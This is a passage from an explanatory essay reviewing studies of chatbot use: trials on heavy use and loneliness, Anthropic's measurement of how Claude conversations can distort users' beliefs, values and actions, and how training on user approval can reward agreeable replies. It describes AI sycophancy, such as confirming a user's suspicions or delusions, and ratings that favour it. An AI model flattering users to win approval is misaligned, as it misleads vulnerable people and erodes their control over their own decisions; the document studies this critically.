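### Heavy use, loneliness and help

In a trial by OpenAI and MIT, heavier users had worse outcomes, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to either a type of topic or a free choice of topic.

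People used the chatbot for an average of about 5 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. Those who used it more ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the AI and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. Participants chose these longer times themselves, though, so people who became lonelier during the month may have used the chatbot more as a result.

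The randomised comparisons were more mixed. After controlling for time spent, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence than text, though these advantages faded with heavy use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones but less dependence. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million conversations and found that a few users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, so an average across all users could easily hide the effects on these users.

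It could also hide people who benefit. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, and some in which chatbots helped prevent suicide. Loneliness also fell slightly in their own trial, but every participant used a chatbot, so they couldn't rule out other causes, such as the season. The earlier findings are compatible with the month-long British trial, where people felt better after a conversation but didn't become healthier. That trial tested a general-purpose model on ordinary adults, so it is weak evidence about software designed for therapy or about someone in crisis with nobody else to talk to.

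### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Trials can't show how often harmful conversations happen in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model classified the conversations, so the researchers didn't have to read people's private chats. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone less in charge of their own life. Lena can illustrate each of them:

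- **Reality distortion** makes a person's beliefs less accurate. Lena suspects that a colleague left her off an email on purpose, and the chatbot tells her that he is clearly trying to push her out.
- **Value judgement distortion** replaces a person's own values with someone else's. Lena asks whether she is a bad daughter for moving away, and accepts the chatbot's verdict without considering what she thinks she owes her parents.
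- **Action distortion** leads a person to act against their own values. Lena has the chatbot write an angry message to the colleague and sends it unchanged, although she would normally have talked to him first.

Anthropic, which employed the lead researchers, published these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
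| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a severe case of the first kind, the AI might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them. Such cases are rare, at one in 1,300 conversations, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. The risk also varies by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

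These are rates of disempowerment potential, the likelihood that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They don't measure how often harm occurred. If Lena asks for a message and sends it, the conversation looks much the same whether the message said what she meant or something she will regret. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell what the person valued or what happened next.

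Sharma and colleagues found some signs of actual distortion. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. These users often seemed to have acted on the belief, for example by ending a relationship. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had done something that seemed to go against their values. These users often regretted it, and a typical comment was "I should have listened to my own intuition". They consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret something seldom return to tell the chatbot. But the classifier makes mistakes, and a transcript can't prove that the AI caused the belief.

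Users usually took an active part, asking for verdicts and scripts, accepting them and coming back for more. Reality distortion most often happened through sycophancy, when the AI confirmed a user's suspicion and the user built on it. A less sycophantic model would help reduce this distortion, but it wouldn't stop people from handing over decisions they would rather have made themselves.

### How training on approval can reward this

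Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or down. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. This was true of all three distortions. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that the person's actions or value judgements had actually become distorted. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

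Training on approval could turn this preference into a habit of the model:

1. The model gives different replies to similar messages. One tells Lena that her colleague is plainly against her, and another asks whether he might have made a mistake.
2. People rate the replies or choose between them, usually straight away.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will prefer.
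4. The developer adjusts the chat model to produce replies that the preference model scores highly.

Lena may regret the angry message a week later, but her regret isn't part of the data. The process can also exaggerate a small preference. In a common method, the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two replies are related to the chance that people prefer the first:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

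If 55% of people prefer the agreeable reply, its score is higher by 0.2. A model that always gave the higher-scoring reply would give the agreeable one to everyone, including the 45% who preferred the other. Developers usually limit how far training can push a model, so the real effect should be smaller, but it goes in the same direction.

Whether this happens depends on what the developer rewards. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes a finding that, in four datasets, the replies people preferred were only slightly more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. It also concludes that most of what preference data reward is appropriate. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and picked the answers the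 preference model scored highest. This didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. Such a preference model doesn't seem to make the problem much worse, but it doesn't solve it either.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a publicly released update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it hasn't disappeared.

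Developers could wait before asking people what they thought of a conversation. If they asked Lena a week later whether she was glad she sent the message, they would learn about some of the regret she didn't yet feel when the conversation ended. They wouldn't find false beliefs she still holds, so they would also have to check the model's claims independently.

### Which kinds of adaptation look safe

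Acknowledging a user's feelings looks safe as long as the substance of the answer stays the same, and current models can often do this when given the balanced instructions. A more reserved manner also looks fairly safe, since people in the month-long trial grew to like it. But it can go too far, since about 16% of those who chose to say goodbye to the most distant version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other settings.

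A model that takes the user's side by default doesn't seem safe, whatever tone it uses. Training a model to be warm about everything is also a bad idea if people will ask it medical questions, at least until someone has tested that model with users who are sad and mistaken.

In the trial, an AI that acted as if it wanted a relationship made people more attached to it, but it was no more useful and its users were no healthier. The trial varied humour, claims of feelings and personal disclosures together, so it can't show how much each contributed to attachment. Suleyman's rule against claiming feelings would remove only some of this behaviour, so it might reduce attachment a lot or hardly at all.

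Memory looks harmless over a month of short conversations, but nobody in these trials used it for years. The trials also left out teenagers and didn't look separately at people in crisis, who may have the most to gain or lose. None of them measured how often lonely people saw their friends after a chatbot encouraged them to, as Lena's might.
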